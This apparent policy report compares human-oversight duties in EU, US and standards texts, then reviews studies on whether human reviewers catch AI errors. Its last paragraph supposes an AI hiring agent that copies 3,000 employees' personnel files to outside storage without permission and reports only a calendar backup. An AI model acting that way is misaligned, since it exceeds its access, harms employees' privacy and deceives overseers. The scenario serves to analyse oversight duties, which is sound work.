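NIST has published a more careful method. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, explain that a plain crosswalk shows only that two items are related, so users still have to read both texts to find out how. The method was designed for cybersecurity and privacy, but they expect it to work for other subjects. One version of it borrows five relationships from set theory:

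- **Equal:** the two controls are the same, though not necessarily word for word.
- **Subset:** the other control contains everything in this one and more. "Train reviewers" is a subset of "train reviewers and test them".
- **Superset:** this control contains everything in the other one and more.
- **Intersecting:** the controls overlap, but each contains something the other doesn't. "Train reviewers and test them" intersects with "train reviewers and log their overrides".
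- **No relationship:** the controls don't overlap.

These relationships determine how much of a company's work on one control counts toward another. An employer that trains and tests its reviewers has also met a duty to train them, but training alone doesn't meet a duty to test them. Meeting either of two controls fully satisfies the other only if they are equal. If they intersect, the employer has to work out which part of its evidence for one counts toward the other.

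Anyone comparing controls must also state whether the comparison covers their wording, their meaning or the results of carrying them out. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two almost identical NIST items on managing digital identities, one referring to "users" and the other to "individuals". The items may be equal in meaning even though their wording only intersects. For human oversight, the results matter most, because two laws can both require "authority" to override a system even though one lets an employer automate its decisions and the other generally doesn't.

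NIST's method can also record that one control supports another, for example as a prerequisite. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act fit this relationship well, because an employer can't authorise a manager to use an override function that the software doesn't have.

The method takes time because people are expected to write down who the mapping is for, what it is meant to achieve and why they chose each relationship, and ideally other experts review a sample. A plain crosswalk takes much less work, which is one reason to make one. Anyone can turn a detailed mapping into a plain crosswalk by deleting the relationships, but restoring them would require reading both texts again.

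### What one vendor lists beside Article 14

The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14* links 14 controls in seven other frameworks to Article 14. They include four from the NIST framework (GOVERN 1.2, GOVERN 3.2, MAP 3.5 and MANAGE 2.4), three from ISO/IEC 42001 (A.6.2.2, A.6.2.6 and A.9.2) and Article 22 of the GDPR. The page doesn't show how any of them relates to Article 14.

MANAGE 2.4 is the best match because it calls for a working way to deactivate a system. GOVERN 1.2 is much weaker because it covers building the characteristics of trustworthy AI into an organisation's policies, a goal so general that it could be matched to almost any article in the Act. The vendor leaves out two NIST items that seem closer: MAP 2.2, on documenting how people may oversee a system's output, and MANAGE 4.1, on monitoring plans that include "appeal and override".

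The three ISO controls cover a system's requirements, its operation and monitoring, and processes for responsible use. Whether they match Article 14 depends on what the company writes to meet them. An employer's specification is useful evidence for Article 14 if it requires an override function that works within a second, but it is no evidence if it requires only that the software rank 400 CVs in under a minute. Both specifications could satisfy the same ISO control, so no crosswalk can establish in advance how much evidence of compliance with the Act that control provides.

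The list also includes "segregation of duties" from the security standard ISO 27001. Under this control, for example, the employee who requests a payment usually can't also approve it. This has little to do with stopping an AI system. It somewhat resembles the rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, but the vendor's summary of Article 14 omits that rule. The summary also mentions stopping the system but leaves out the need for a safe state, which is dangerous for anyone designing an insulin pump.

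Article 22 is the most misleading entry. It is widely thought to require human involvement, which Baum and Laux consider "structurally different" from the oversight in Article 14. As with the bank's credit-scoring system, evidence of compliance with one article may prove nothing about compliance with the other.

### The crosswalks on NIST's website

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists crosswalks between its AI framework and other texts. NIST checks that each crosswalk represents its own framework accurately, but a listing doesn't mean that NIST endorses the other text or that either text fully covers the other. The only entry on EU law dates from January 2023 and compares NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI with the proposed AI Act. The EU adopted the Act in a different form in 2024, so the list has no crosswalk for the final Article 14.

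NIST has a crosswalk, provided by Microsoft, that compares its framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The crosswalk mostly cites the standard's guidance annex, which is numbered to match its controls. For MAP 3.5, it lists guidance on responsible design and development, technical documentation and information for users. For MANAGE 2.4, which is about switching off a failing system, it lists the same three plus guidance on intended use. An employer could collect evidence for all four without showing that it can switch a system off.

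Together, the rows for the vendor's four NIST items cite 14 different parts of the ISO standard, none of which is among the three ISO controls that the vendor ties to Article 14. Suppose two employers want to reuse their ISO evidence for Article 14. One follows the vendor's page and collects monitoring records, while the other starts from MAP 3.5, follows Microsoft's crosswalk and collects technical documentation.

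This doesn't prove that either crosswalk is wrong. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that relationships carry over from one mapping to the next, since each mapping has its own purpose and assumptions. But a user who sees only item numbers can't tell what those assumptions were.

Microsoft's crosswalk also contains slips. It lists item B.3.2 as "AI roles and responsibilities" on the row for GOVERN 2.1, but as "Management review inputs" on the row for GOVERN 3.2. Microsoft probably meant roles and responsibilities, but an employer would have to check the ISO standard.

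### What the Commission's scientists found

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, has examined whether existing standards meet the AI Act's requirements. In JRC (2023), a study of standards from the engineering association IEEE, two experts assessed each document independently and then agreed on a score from 0 to 1 for each requirement. The score is roughly the share of the requirement that the standard covers, multiplied by how deeply it covers it. A standard that dealt with half of Article 14 in half the necessary detail would score about 0.25, but a crosswalk that only lists matches would show it the same way as a standard that scored 1.

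The study counted human oversight among the areas that still lacked suitable standards. It also found that a standard can require more than the law. The highest transparency levels in one IEEE draft required explanations of a system's decisions, which may be hard to produce in practice and which the Act doesn't strictly require for human oversight. A company that treated the two as equivalent might spend months on explanations it doesn't need.

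International standards, such as those from ISO, did somewhat better. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) found that the standards under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements and that Europe already planned its own standards for many of the remaining gaps. Both studies appeared before the EU agreed on the final Act.

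JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief on the final text, explains why an ISO standard can cover the right subject and still not be enough. International standards tend to protect the goals of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If hiring software wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, the applicant loses a chance at the job, but the employer may lose very little because it has 399 others.

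ISO/IEC 42001 also covers a system's effects on individuals, and the JRC accepts that some of the standard's clauses are relevant. But the JRC objects that existing standards often focus on the organisation, while the Act needs standards for particular systems and products.

The JRC wants standards to explain how providers should choose human oversight measures, implement them and test whether they reduce the risks, "involving natural persons as required". It also wants the results to be verifiable. MAP 3.5, by contrast, leaves the content of the assessment to the organisation.

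The JRC adds that a document containing only guidance can't create a presumption of conformity. The unfinished ISO/IEC 42105 therefore would not create one on its own, even though it is entirely about human oversight.

### The official crosswalk still to come

The European Commission says that a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal comes with an annex mapping the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses. DIN lists such an annex at the end of the draft standard on human oversight. If the Journal cites the final version, the annex will be the first crosswalk for Article 14 with legal weight. According to the Commission's 2025 draft request for standards, a provider will be able to rely on all or only parts of the standard.

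EN 18286 is the EU's new quality management standard. The draft in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) contains a one-page annex on how its clauses correspond to ISO/IEC 42001. The annex should help a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate find documents it can reuse, but it is only informative and doesn't make the certificate a substitute for the European standard.

### Eighteen seconds per applicant

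Suppose an employer's software scores and ranks 400 applicants for 20 interviews. One manager has two hours to review them, or 18 seconds each. The manager has been trained on the software and sees the main reasons for each score. The manager can open every CV, move anyone up the ranking and pause the system, and must click to confirm each rejection. The employer has described this process in a policy, assessed it and followed it. The employer offers no review to people who complain. Assume every text below applies.

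Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need more than three minutes for an 800-word CV. In 18 seconds, they would get through about 70 words. The manager has the authority and competence to change a decision but can't consider all the relevant data about 400 people. Most of the rejections would probably count as solely automated under Article 22, so the employer would need one of the three exceptions.

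California's test would probably give the same result, because the manager has no time to analyse the CVs alongside the scores. But the employer could still automate the rejections if it met the state's extra duties.

The software probably meets Article 14, since the manager can understand, override and stop it. The employer's compliance with Article 26 is less certain. If the "necessary support" for overseers includes time, 18 seconds may be too little. If the provider's instructions called for two minutes per applicant, the manager would need more than 13 hours and the employer would clearly be in breach.

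In Colorado, the employer fails because rejected applicants can't get a human review. The time spent on the original decision hardly matters. If 5% of the 380 rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took 15 minutes, the extra work would total less than five hours, and the employer would struggle to call that commercially unreasonable.

The employer would satisfy MAP 3.5 because it has defined, assessed and documented its process in line with its own policies. It could probably also pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, unless the auditor questioned a risk assessment that found 18 seconds sufficient.

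| Text | Who oversees | With what authority | With what information | In how much time | Does the arrangement pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A competent manager | To change any decision | The CVs, mostly unread | No minimum, but too little to consider each person | Probably not, so the employer needs an exception |
| California | A manager who can interpret the scores | To change any decision | Scores and CVs, but little analysis | No minimum, but too little for analysis | Probably not, so extra duties apply |
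| AI Act Article 14 | A person the employer assigns | To override and stop the system | Scores, reasons and the system's limits | Not specified | Probably |
| AI Act Article 26 | A trained manager | To use those powers | The provider's instructions | Enough, if "support" includes time | Uncertain |
| Colorado | Nobody reviews complaints | None | None | No deadline | No |
| MAP 3.5 | Whoever the policy names | Whatever the policy gives | Whatever the policy provides | 18 seconds, as documented | Yes |
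| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whoever the employer assigns | Whatever the employer gives | Whatever the employer provides | 18 seconds, as documented | Probably |

If these controls were equivalent, a change that helped the employer pass one of them would help it pass the others too. Changing one fact at a time shows that this isn't so:

- If the manager gets 10 minutes per applicant, or about 67 hours in total, the employer probably passes the GDPR and California tests, and most of the doubt about Article 26 disappears. The other results stay the same.
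- If the employer adds a trained reviewer for complaints, it can pass in Colorado. This would also provide one of the safeguards it needs under some of the GDPR's exceptions, but the original rejections would still be automated.
- If the provider removes the explanations and the pause function, the software probably fails Article 14. A manager with enough time could still meet the GDPR and California tests by reading the CVs and deciding independently.
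- If the employer deletes its policy and records, it fails MAP 3.5 and the ISO audit, even if the manager continues to read exactly the same CVs.

The manager could also spend three minutes on each of the top 40 candidates instead of an average of 18 seconds on each of the 400. This might well produce a better shortlist, and neither MAP 3.5 nor ISO/IEC 42001 would prevent it. But the other 360 would be rejected unread, including anyone the software ranked near the bottom because it misread their CV. An employer that cares mainly about the quality of its hires might choose this method, but Article 22 applies to each rejected candidate.

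### Which pairs match

The table combines the relationships in NIST's method with the results of the example.

| Pair | Relationship | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and California's test | Nearly equal in meaning, but different in effect | Both ask whether a competent person with authority considered the case, but only the GDPR generally prohibits decisions that fail |
| MAP 3.5 and ISO/IEC 42001's controls on roles and processes | Close match | Both let the organisation write its own procedure, though ISO adds the possibility of certification |
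| Article 14 and MANAGE 2.4 | Intersecting | Both cover stopping a system, but Article 14 adds a safe state and MANAGE 2.4 adds assigned responsibilities |
| Colorado's review and the GDPR's right to human intervention | Intersecting | Both provide a person afterwards, but Colorado also covers decisions a person made with the system's help |
| Article 14 and Article 26 | Prerequisite | The overseer needs controls before the employer can let them use those controls |
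| Article 14 and GDPR Article 22 | Different in kind | One concerns what a person can do to the system, the other whether a person took part in the decision |
| Article 14 and MAP 3.5 | Different in kind | One requires working controls, the other a documented process |

Paired controls that require different kinds of things can still share some evidence. An oversight procedure under MAP 3.5 might describe how the manager uses the pause function, and a provider could include that description in its file for Article 14. But the provider would also have to show that the function works.

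Even the closest legal match can have different consequences when human review is inadequate. An employer could use its records of how reviewers analysed CVs in California to show human involvement in France. But if those records showed that reviewers had barely looked at the CVs, the employer could continue in California by accepting the extra duties, while in France it might have to stop.

### When a crosswalk is useful

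The main argument for crosswalks is that companies shouldn't have to prove the same fact several times. If a manager has completed a course on the hiring software, the certificate can support a claim under Article 26, GOVERN 2.2 and ISO/IEC 42001. Less paperwork could even improve oversight. An employer that saved 40 hours of duplicated work could give the manager six more minutes for each of the 400 applicants, although a crosswalk doesn't require it to.

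This works well for facts that don't change from one law to another, such as who attended a course, which systems the company uses and when it last tested them. It works much less well for judgements such as "effective", "meaningful" or "adequate", because these depend on the purpose of each text, and the purposes differ. The saving also shrinks if the matches are only partial. If 10 of the vendor's 17 matched controls still needed half the usual eight hours of work, the employer would save 96 hours instead of 136.

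Crosswalks can also reveal gaps. The Art of Service counts 26 of its 43 AI Act controls as gaps for a company with ISO/IEC 42001, so by its count the certificate alone is not enough. A careful mapper should report a gap when in doubt, because a wrongly reported gap creates some unnecessary work, while a wrongly reported match may leave a missing override undiscovered until someone needs it.

The vendor's figures raise a question about how strict its review was. It examined 88 possible matches between ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act and rejected none, which it attributes to the small size of the set. But it rejected 10 of the 72 it examined between the AI Act and the NIST framework, a smaller set.

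A crosswalk is more useful when it marks partial matches and notes what is missing, because a company can then act on the gaps. *EU AI Act* (Saxton, 2026) compares the Act with Saxton's own framework for organisations that adopt AI. Of the 31 items listed, 17 have a direct match, 13 have a partial one and one is out of scope. For the duty to follow a provider's instructions, Saxton lists four partial matches and explains that the framework requires an organisation to obtain the instructions but not to build them into staff guidance and monitoring.

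Even so, a good format doesn't guarantee a correct match. Saxton summarizes Article 26(2) as requiring overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. Saxton marks one control as a direct match, with high confidence, because it names the reviewer, gives them information and the authority to override or stop the system, and requires training. The explanation doesn't mention support. Unless the full control covers it, the employer whose manager has 18 seconds per applicant would meet the control but might still be in breach of Article 26.

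## Whether human reviewers catch errors

Nearly every duty to oversee an AI system in use depends on people noticing when the system is wrong. Researchers have tested how well people do this, with mostly discouraging results. Even a trained reviewer who can override hiring software and has enough time for each applicant may miss most of the software's mistakes.

### Green's two objections

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies. Twenty restrict "solely automated" decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's recommendations, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

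Green's first objection is that people can't do the job these policies give them. An official who sees a risk score of 7 out of 10 may have no independent way to tell that it should be 4. Stronger legal wording, such as a requirement for "meaningful" involvement, doesn't help the official recognise a wrong score.

The second objection is that these policies make flawed algorithms easier to adopt. A welfare agency might struggle to defend letting an inaccurate fraud detector stop payments by itself. If it promises that a caseworker will check every alert, critics may accept the detector, even if the caseworker can't tell false alerts from real ones and so protects no one. This objection is harder to prove than the first, since some agencies would have bought the software anyway.

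Green wants algorithms to be supervised through "institutional oversight", in which an agency must first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public then reviews the justification, and the agency needs democratic approval to go ahead. Canada's self-scored assessments fall short of this. The US weapons directive is closer to Green's standard of evidence, though the public has almost no part in its reviews.

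### Who takes the blame

When a reviewer misses an error, the agency that chose the algorithm can blame the reviewer. Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after face-recognition software misidentified him, and the police chief blamed careless detective work.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology instead, and the nearest human operator bears the harm. Elish also calls operators "liability sponges" because they tend to absorb responsibility that nobody else has clearly accepted.

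One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not directly show the water level in a key tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Less than two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but the plant's designers had not given them the reading they needed, and its managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

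The hiring manager with 18 seconds per applicant could easily end up in the same position. An auditor would find the manager's click beside all 380 rejections, but perhaps no record of who allowed only two hours for 400 people. The AI Act partly guards against this by directing its fines at providers and deployers, but it doesn't stop an employer from disciplining the manager.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that companies use the phrase "human in the loop" much as polluters use green labels. The phrase suits a remotely operated robot, whose sensors inform the operator and whose motors carry out the operator's commands. A loan decision usually has no such loop, because a clerk who refuses someone who would have repaid never finds out. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that a human in the loop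 is becoming the default safeguard in US rules on government AI.

None of this proves that reviewers are useless. A company can give a misleading label to a process that works, and managers can unfairly blame a reviewer who catches most errors. Whether Green's first objection holds depends on what reviewers do when a system is wrong.

### Professionals with a fair and a biased system

The JRC tested this in 2023 in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers used the results to build prediction systems for hiring and lending. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic"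 version used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

The researchers then asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals to make 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third worked alone, a third received advice from the fair system, and a third received advice from the generic system. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well.

Participants who worked alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, they no longer favoured women but still showed bias over nationality. With the generic system, they discriminated against women and Italians. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one.

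The researchers had warned participants that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so they could see that the system gave a man two plus signs and a woman two minus signs. Article 14 of the AI Act relies on similar warnings and explanations, but the two together didn't prevent the discrimination in this experiment.

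Yet the participants often overrode the system, partly to suit their own preferences. Even when it clearly recommended one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following its advice. An inspector who looked only at how often they disagreed with the system might have thought the oversight was working well.

The systems were random forests, an older and fairly simple machine-learning method. Each applicant was described by only six characteristics, whereas a real recruiter could read a CV or call a referee. The payments rewarded participants for choosing strong performers, regardless of fairness, as many workplaces do. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted better guidance on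 when to override a system, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This finding is awkward for the Commission, which proposed Article 14, although the Act doesn't rely on oversight alone.

A US experiment had similar results. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI systems that preferred candidates of a particular race. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants' choices reflected the systems' bias. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal their unconscious associations.

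### When the AI is better than the person

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. As *Humanwashing* summarises it, the combination did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Adding a person made the results worse when the AI was the better of the two, but the combination outperformed both when the person was better.

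The meta-analysis is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of AI, because the systems it covered were much weaker than today's. Its pattern still matters, because if people mainly add value where they are better than the system, they will add less as systems improve, unless they know something the system doesn't. The warehouse manager who knows about a dentist appointment has that kind of knowledge, but someone who rereads the same data as the software usually doesn't.

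Expecting a human and an AI together to beat the better of the two is also a demanding test. A doctor using an AI tool could do worse than the tool alone and still do much better than without it. Patients would then benefit from the tool, but the doctor wouldn't be an effective check on it.

### Experience and training

Medicine offers some of the clearest evidence, because researchers can often establish the right answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

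| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at ordinary results would have seen little reason to prefer the experts. When the suggestion was wrong, the experts were more than twice as likely as the beginners to get the answer right, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

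The 2023 study used a simulated AI, so it measures how people respond to bad advice, not how often real products give it. A system that was wrong in 30% of cases would be a poor product today. Better systems make fewer mistakes, but reviewers may not be better at noticing them. A radiologist who has seen 500 correct suggestions in a row has less reason to doubt the next one than a radiologist who has seen ten.

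More recent work also suggests that experience helps. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, the odds of automation bias were about 91% lower among those at the higher level of training. The exact figure is unreliable because the sample was very small and the residents read descriptions of scans instead of the scans themselves.

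NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers inserted serious errors into the model's suggestions for one group. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the model, and those who received the flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse about the diagnosis.

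The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone in it had taken the course, but it does show that doctors can still miss errors after 20 hours of training. Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to have both competence and training. A deployer can buy a training course in a week, but the radiologists' results suggest that years of experience in the field help more.

### Explanations and time pressure

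Many of the laws rely on explanations to help the reviewer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study published in November, compared AI advice with and without explanations. Explanations made participants slightly more likely to respond correctly overall, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points depending on how the system presented its advice. They may have helped people accept good advice, but there was no sign that they helped people reject bad advice. When the advice was wrong, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, a difference that could easily be chance.

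*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to check independently. A quick way to check the facts might therefore help reviewers more than an explanation would. For example, each claim in a summary could link to the page of the file it came from.

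An AI agent's work is harder to check because the reviewer has to follow a long series of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of how people review this work. When it was shown in the usual way, as a long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had a large effect. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. That is bad for oversight because a confident reviewer has less reason to ask for help.

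The recent evidence on time pressure is thinner and mostly self-reported. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants who were short of time prioritized finishing a task over understanding how the AI had produced its output, but they checked more carefully when the stakes seemed high. This is sensible, but it protects other people only if the reviewer judges the stakes correctly. A recruiter with 400 applications may see a rejection as routine even when it is very important to the applicant.

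Some participants also realized only later that they had stopped paying attention, and some stayed active without really thinking about the content. Logged clicks and follow-up questions are therefore weak evidence that someone was reviewing the work.

### How a reviewer can add errors

Reviewers need to leave correct output alone as well as catch errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test must measure both.

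Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 300 of them are wrong. A reviewer checks them all and corrects 40% of the wrong ones, about the rate at which participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode bad advice. That fixes 120 errors and leaves 180. If the reviewer also overturns 2% of the 9,700 correct decisions, that adds 194 errors, for a total of 374, compared with 300 without the reviewer.

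A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of decisions the system gets wrong, *c* is the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrides. With a 3% error rate, there are more than 32 correct decisions for every wrong one, so a reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors must wrongly override less than about 1.24% of the correct decisions to reduce the total. If that reviewer wrongly overrode 2% of them, the number of errors would rise.

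The same reviewer can be valuable with a poor system and harmful with a good one:

| Wrong decisions in 10,000 | Errors the reviewer corrects | Sound decisions the reviewer spoils | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 780 |
| 300 | 120 | 194 | 374 |
| 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 |

This may help explain why people made results worse in studies where the AI was better than they were. It also means a company can't test its reviewers once and rely on the result for years. If the supplier cuts the system's error rate from 10% to 1%, reviewers who used to remove a fifth of the errors could more than double them.

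Counting errors gives them all equal weight, but they are rarely equally harmful. In the example with 300 wrong decisions, the reviewer is still worthwhile if each error the reviewer corrects would have done more than about 1.6 times as much harm as each error the reviewer introduces. If the system's typical mistake is to send a seriously ill patient home and the reviewer's is to order an unnecessary scan, most people would want the reviewer.

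A company can also give the reviewer fewer cases. Suppose the reviewer sees 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions, chosen because the applicant objected or the system's confidence was low. Suppose also that these contain 150 of the errors. At the same rates, the reviewer corrects 60 errors and introduces 17, which leaves 257 errors across all 10,000 decisions.

But people may do worse on such cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had answered correctly. On the questions it had answered wrongly, where people most needed to outperform it, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to rule out chance. This supports the Dutch authority's suggestion that reviewers decide some cases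 before seeing the system's answer.

### Why two reviewers may not be much better than one

Adding a second reviewer, as the AI Act does for biometric matches, can catch more errors. If each reviewer catches 60% of errors and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same error 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so together they will catch 84%.

Two reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. Suppose each reviewer catches 90% of the 150 easiest errors and 30% of the 150 hardest, or 60% overall. Together they would catch about 99% of the easy ones but only 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. If both relied on the same misleading explanation and missed exactly the same errors, adding the second reviewer would leave the total at 60%.

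People may also try less hard when they know that someone else is checking. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) compared people who monitored an automated system alone with people who did so in pairs. Pair members who expected no individual feedback made fewer checks and each found 25% fewer failures, so that together they did no better than one person working alone. Those who expected individual feedback worked as hard as people working alone, and their pairs did better. This is an older laboratory study of simpler automation, but the cause was how people behave in groups, which better AI wouldn't change.

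A company also has to decide what happens when two reviewers disagree. Suppose each one catches 60% of 300 errors and wrongly objects to 2% of the 9,700 sound decisions, and their mistakes are fully independent:

| Rule | Errors caught | Sound decisions spoiled | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 180 | 194 | 314 |
| Two, and either can overturn a decision | 252 | 384 | 432 |
| Two, and both must agree to overturn it | 108 | 4 | 196 |

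The rule that catches the most errors also leaves the most errors in total, while the rule that catches the fewest leaves the fewest. The first rule may still be right if missed errors are much worse than unnecessary overrides. For biometric matches, either reviewer can block the stadium from acting. More banned supporters may get in, but that is better than throwing out innocent people. The balance is less obvious for credit refusals, and a law that only requires two reviewers does not settle it.

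### What supporters of human oversight reply

The main reply to Green is that these experiments show how people perform under bad conditions. The participants in the JRC study had no detailed case files, received no feedback and had little guidance on when to override. Sterz and colleagues never claimed that oversight works under such conditions. None of these experiments gave people everything that supporters recommend, so a well-supported reviewer might do considerably better, though supporters have not shown this.

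Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly difficult forms of effective oversight. A person can take over when the system fails, detect its individual errors, or reach "synergy", where they also leave correct output unchanged and may do better with the AI than either would alone. The reviewer who corrects 120 errors and adds 194 detects errors but falls well short of synergy. A law that only requires someone who can take over from a failed system sets a much easier task, and these experiments don't show that people can't do it.

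Gaube and colleagues also distinguish the person who corrects individual outputs from those who monitor the system over time and can have it redesigned. In the JRC experiment, the system was biased against women because it used gender to grade people. Removing gender from the system worked better than asking hundreds of professionals to watch for the bias.

The EDPS agrees with the sceptics on this point. According to its 2026 checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a design problem, and organisations shouldn't put it into use until they have fixed it. The checklist then goes further than any of the laws in asking organisations to find out how well their reviewers perform:

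- Organisations regularly plant wrong outputs, where this won't harm anyone or distract the operators, and record how accurately and quickly operators respond.
- They measure operators' average reaction time.
- They periodically have operators decide without the system's help, and rotate them between tasks so that they don't work on autopilot.
- They record how often operators override the system and how often they disagree with each other.
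- They audit a sample of decisions, for example 10%, that includes different outcomes.

Recording disagreements helps show whether two reviewers are independent. The two reviewers in the last table would disagree on roughly 520 of the 10,000 decisions. If a company's records showed only 20 disagreements, the second reviewer would probably be copying the first.

Some of these measures could mislead an organisation that used them alone. The reviewer who leaves 374 errors overrides 314 of 10,000 decisions, which is close to the system's 300 mistakes, but 62% of those overrides are wrong. Reaction times could also mislead, because people in the study of AI agents became faster without becoming more accurate.

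Planted errors are much better evidence if there are enough of them. If a reviewer catches six out of ten, their true rate could plausibly be between about 26% and 88%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The organisation also needs to mix in plenty of sound decisions, or someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Spain's forced-error test could provide both planted errors and sound decisions, if deployers ran it with enough cases.

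### Checklists or experiments

A regulator still has to decide what counts as compliance. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum compare two ways of checking whether a company meets Article 14. One is a checklist, which an auditor might use to check whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. This is quick and cheap, and a small company can prepare for it.

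A company can pass an audit without having effective oversight. The professionals in the JRC study were warned about the system's bias, which would have met a requirement to warn reviewers, but the warning made no visible difference. A longer checklist wouldn't necessarily help, since auditors could add items about skills, shift lengths and screen design without learning whether reviewers catch errors.

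The alternative is an experiment in which overseers supervise the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice problems, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs. A company could also compare two screen designs to see which helps more. Langer and colleagues warn that this requires specialists in psychology or user research, that the results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the test after the software or the staff change. Some goals also have no agreed right answer. Researchers can count missed tumours, but before they can count unfair rejections, they have to choose between definitions of fairness that can't all be satisfied at once.

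They suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment only if the result is unclear. That would keep costs down, but a company could pass every check on warnings, training and stop buttons while its reviewers miss 60% of the errors. It would be safer to decide whether to run an experiment based on the stakes and the number of people affected. A bank that refuses 50,000 applicants a year can afford to test its reviewers with a few hundred prepared cases, while a shop that hires three people a year can't. The provider of the shop's software could run one good experiment for all its small customers, although their staff might perform differently from the people tested.

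Companies and regulators would also have to decide what to do if testing produced a bad result. Suppose the bank finds that its reviewers increase the number of errors from 300 to 374. It could give them fewer cases, hire more experienced people or hide the system's answer until they have formed their own view. If none of that worked and accuracy were the only concern, the bank should remove the reviewers. But its refusals would then clearly be solely automated under Article 22, so it would need one of the three exceptions.

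Keeping the reviewers might not solve the bank's legal problem either. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends a "presumption of automation by default" wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. If the reviewers accepted most of the planted errors in a test, that would be good evidence of such reliance. A bank that expects that result has a reason not to run the test, so regulators may have to require it.

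## Which duties could catch a capable model that misbehaves

The errors a company plants to test its reviewers stay on the screen until someone notices them, but a misbehaving model can act where nobody is looking and leave a record that seems normal. Suppose an employer uses an AI agent to sort job applications and arrange interviews. One night the agent copies the personnel files of 3,000 employees, without permission, to a storage account outside the company. In its summary of the night's work, it reports only a backup of the interview calendar.

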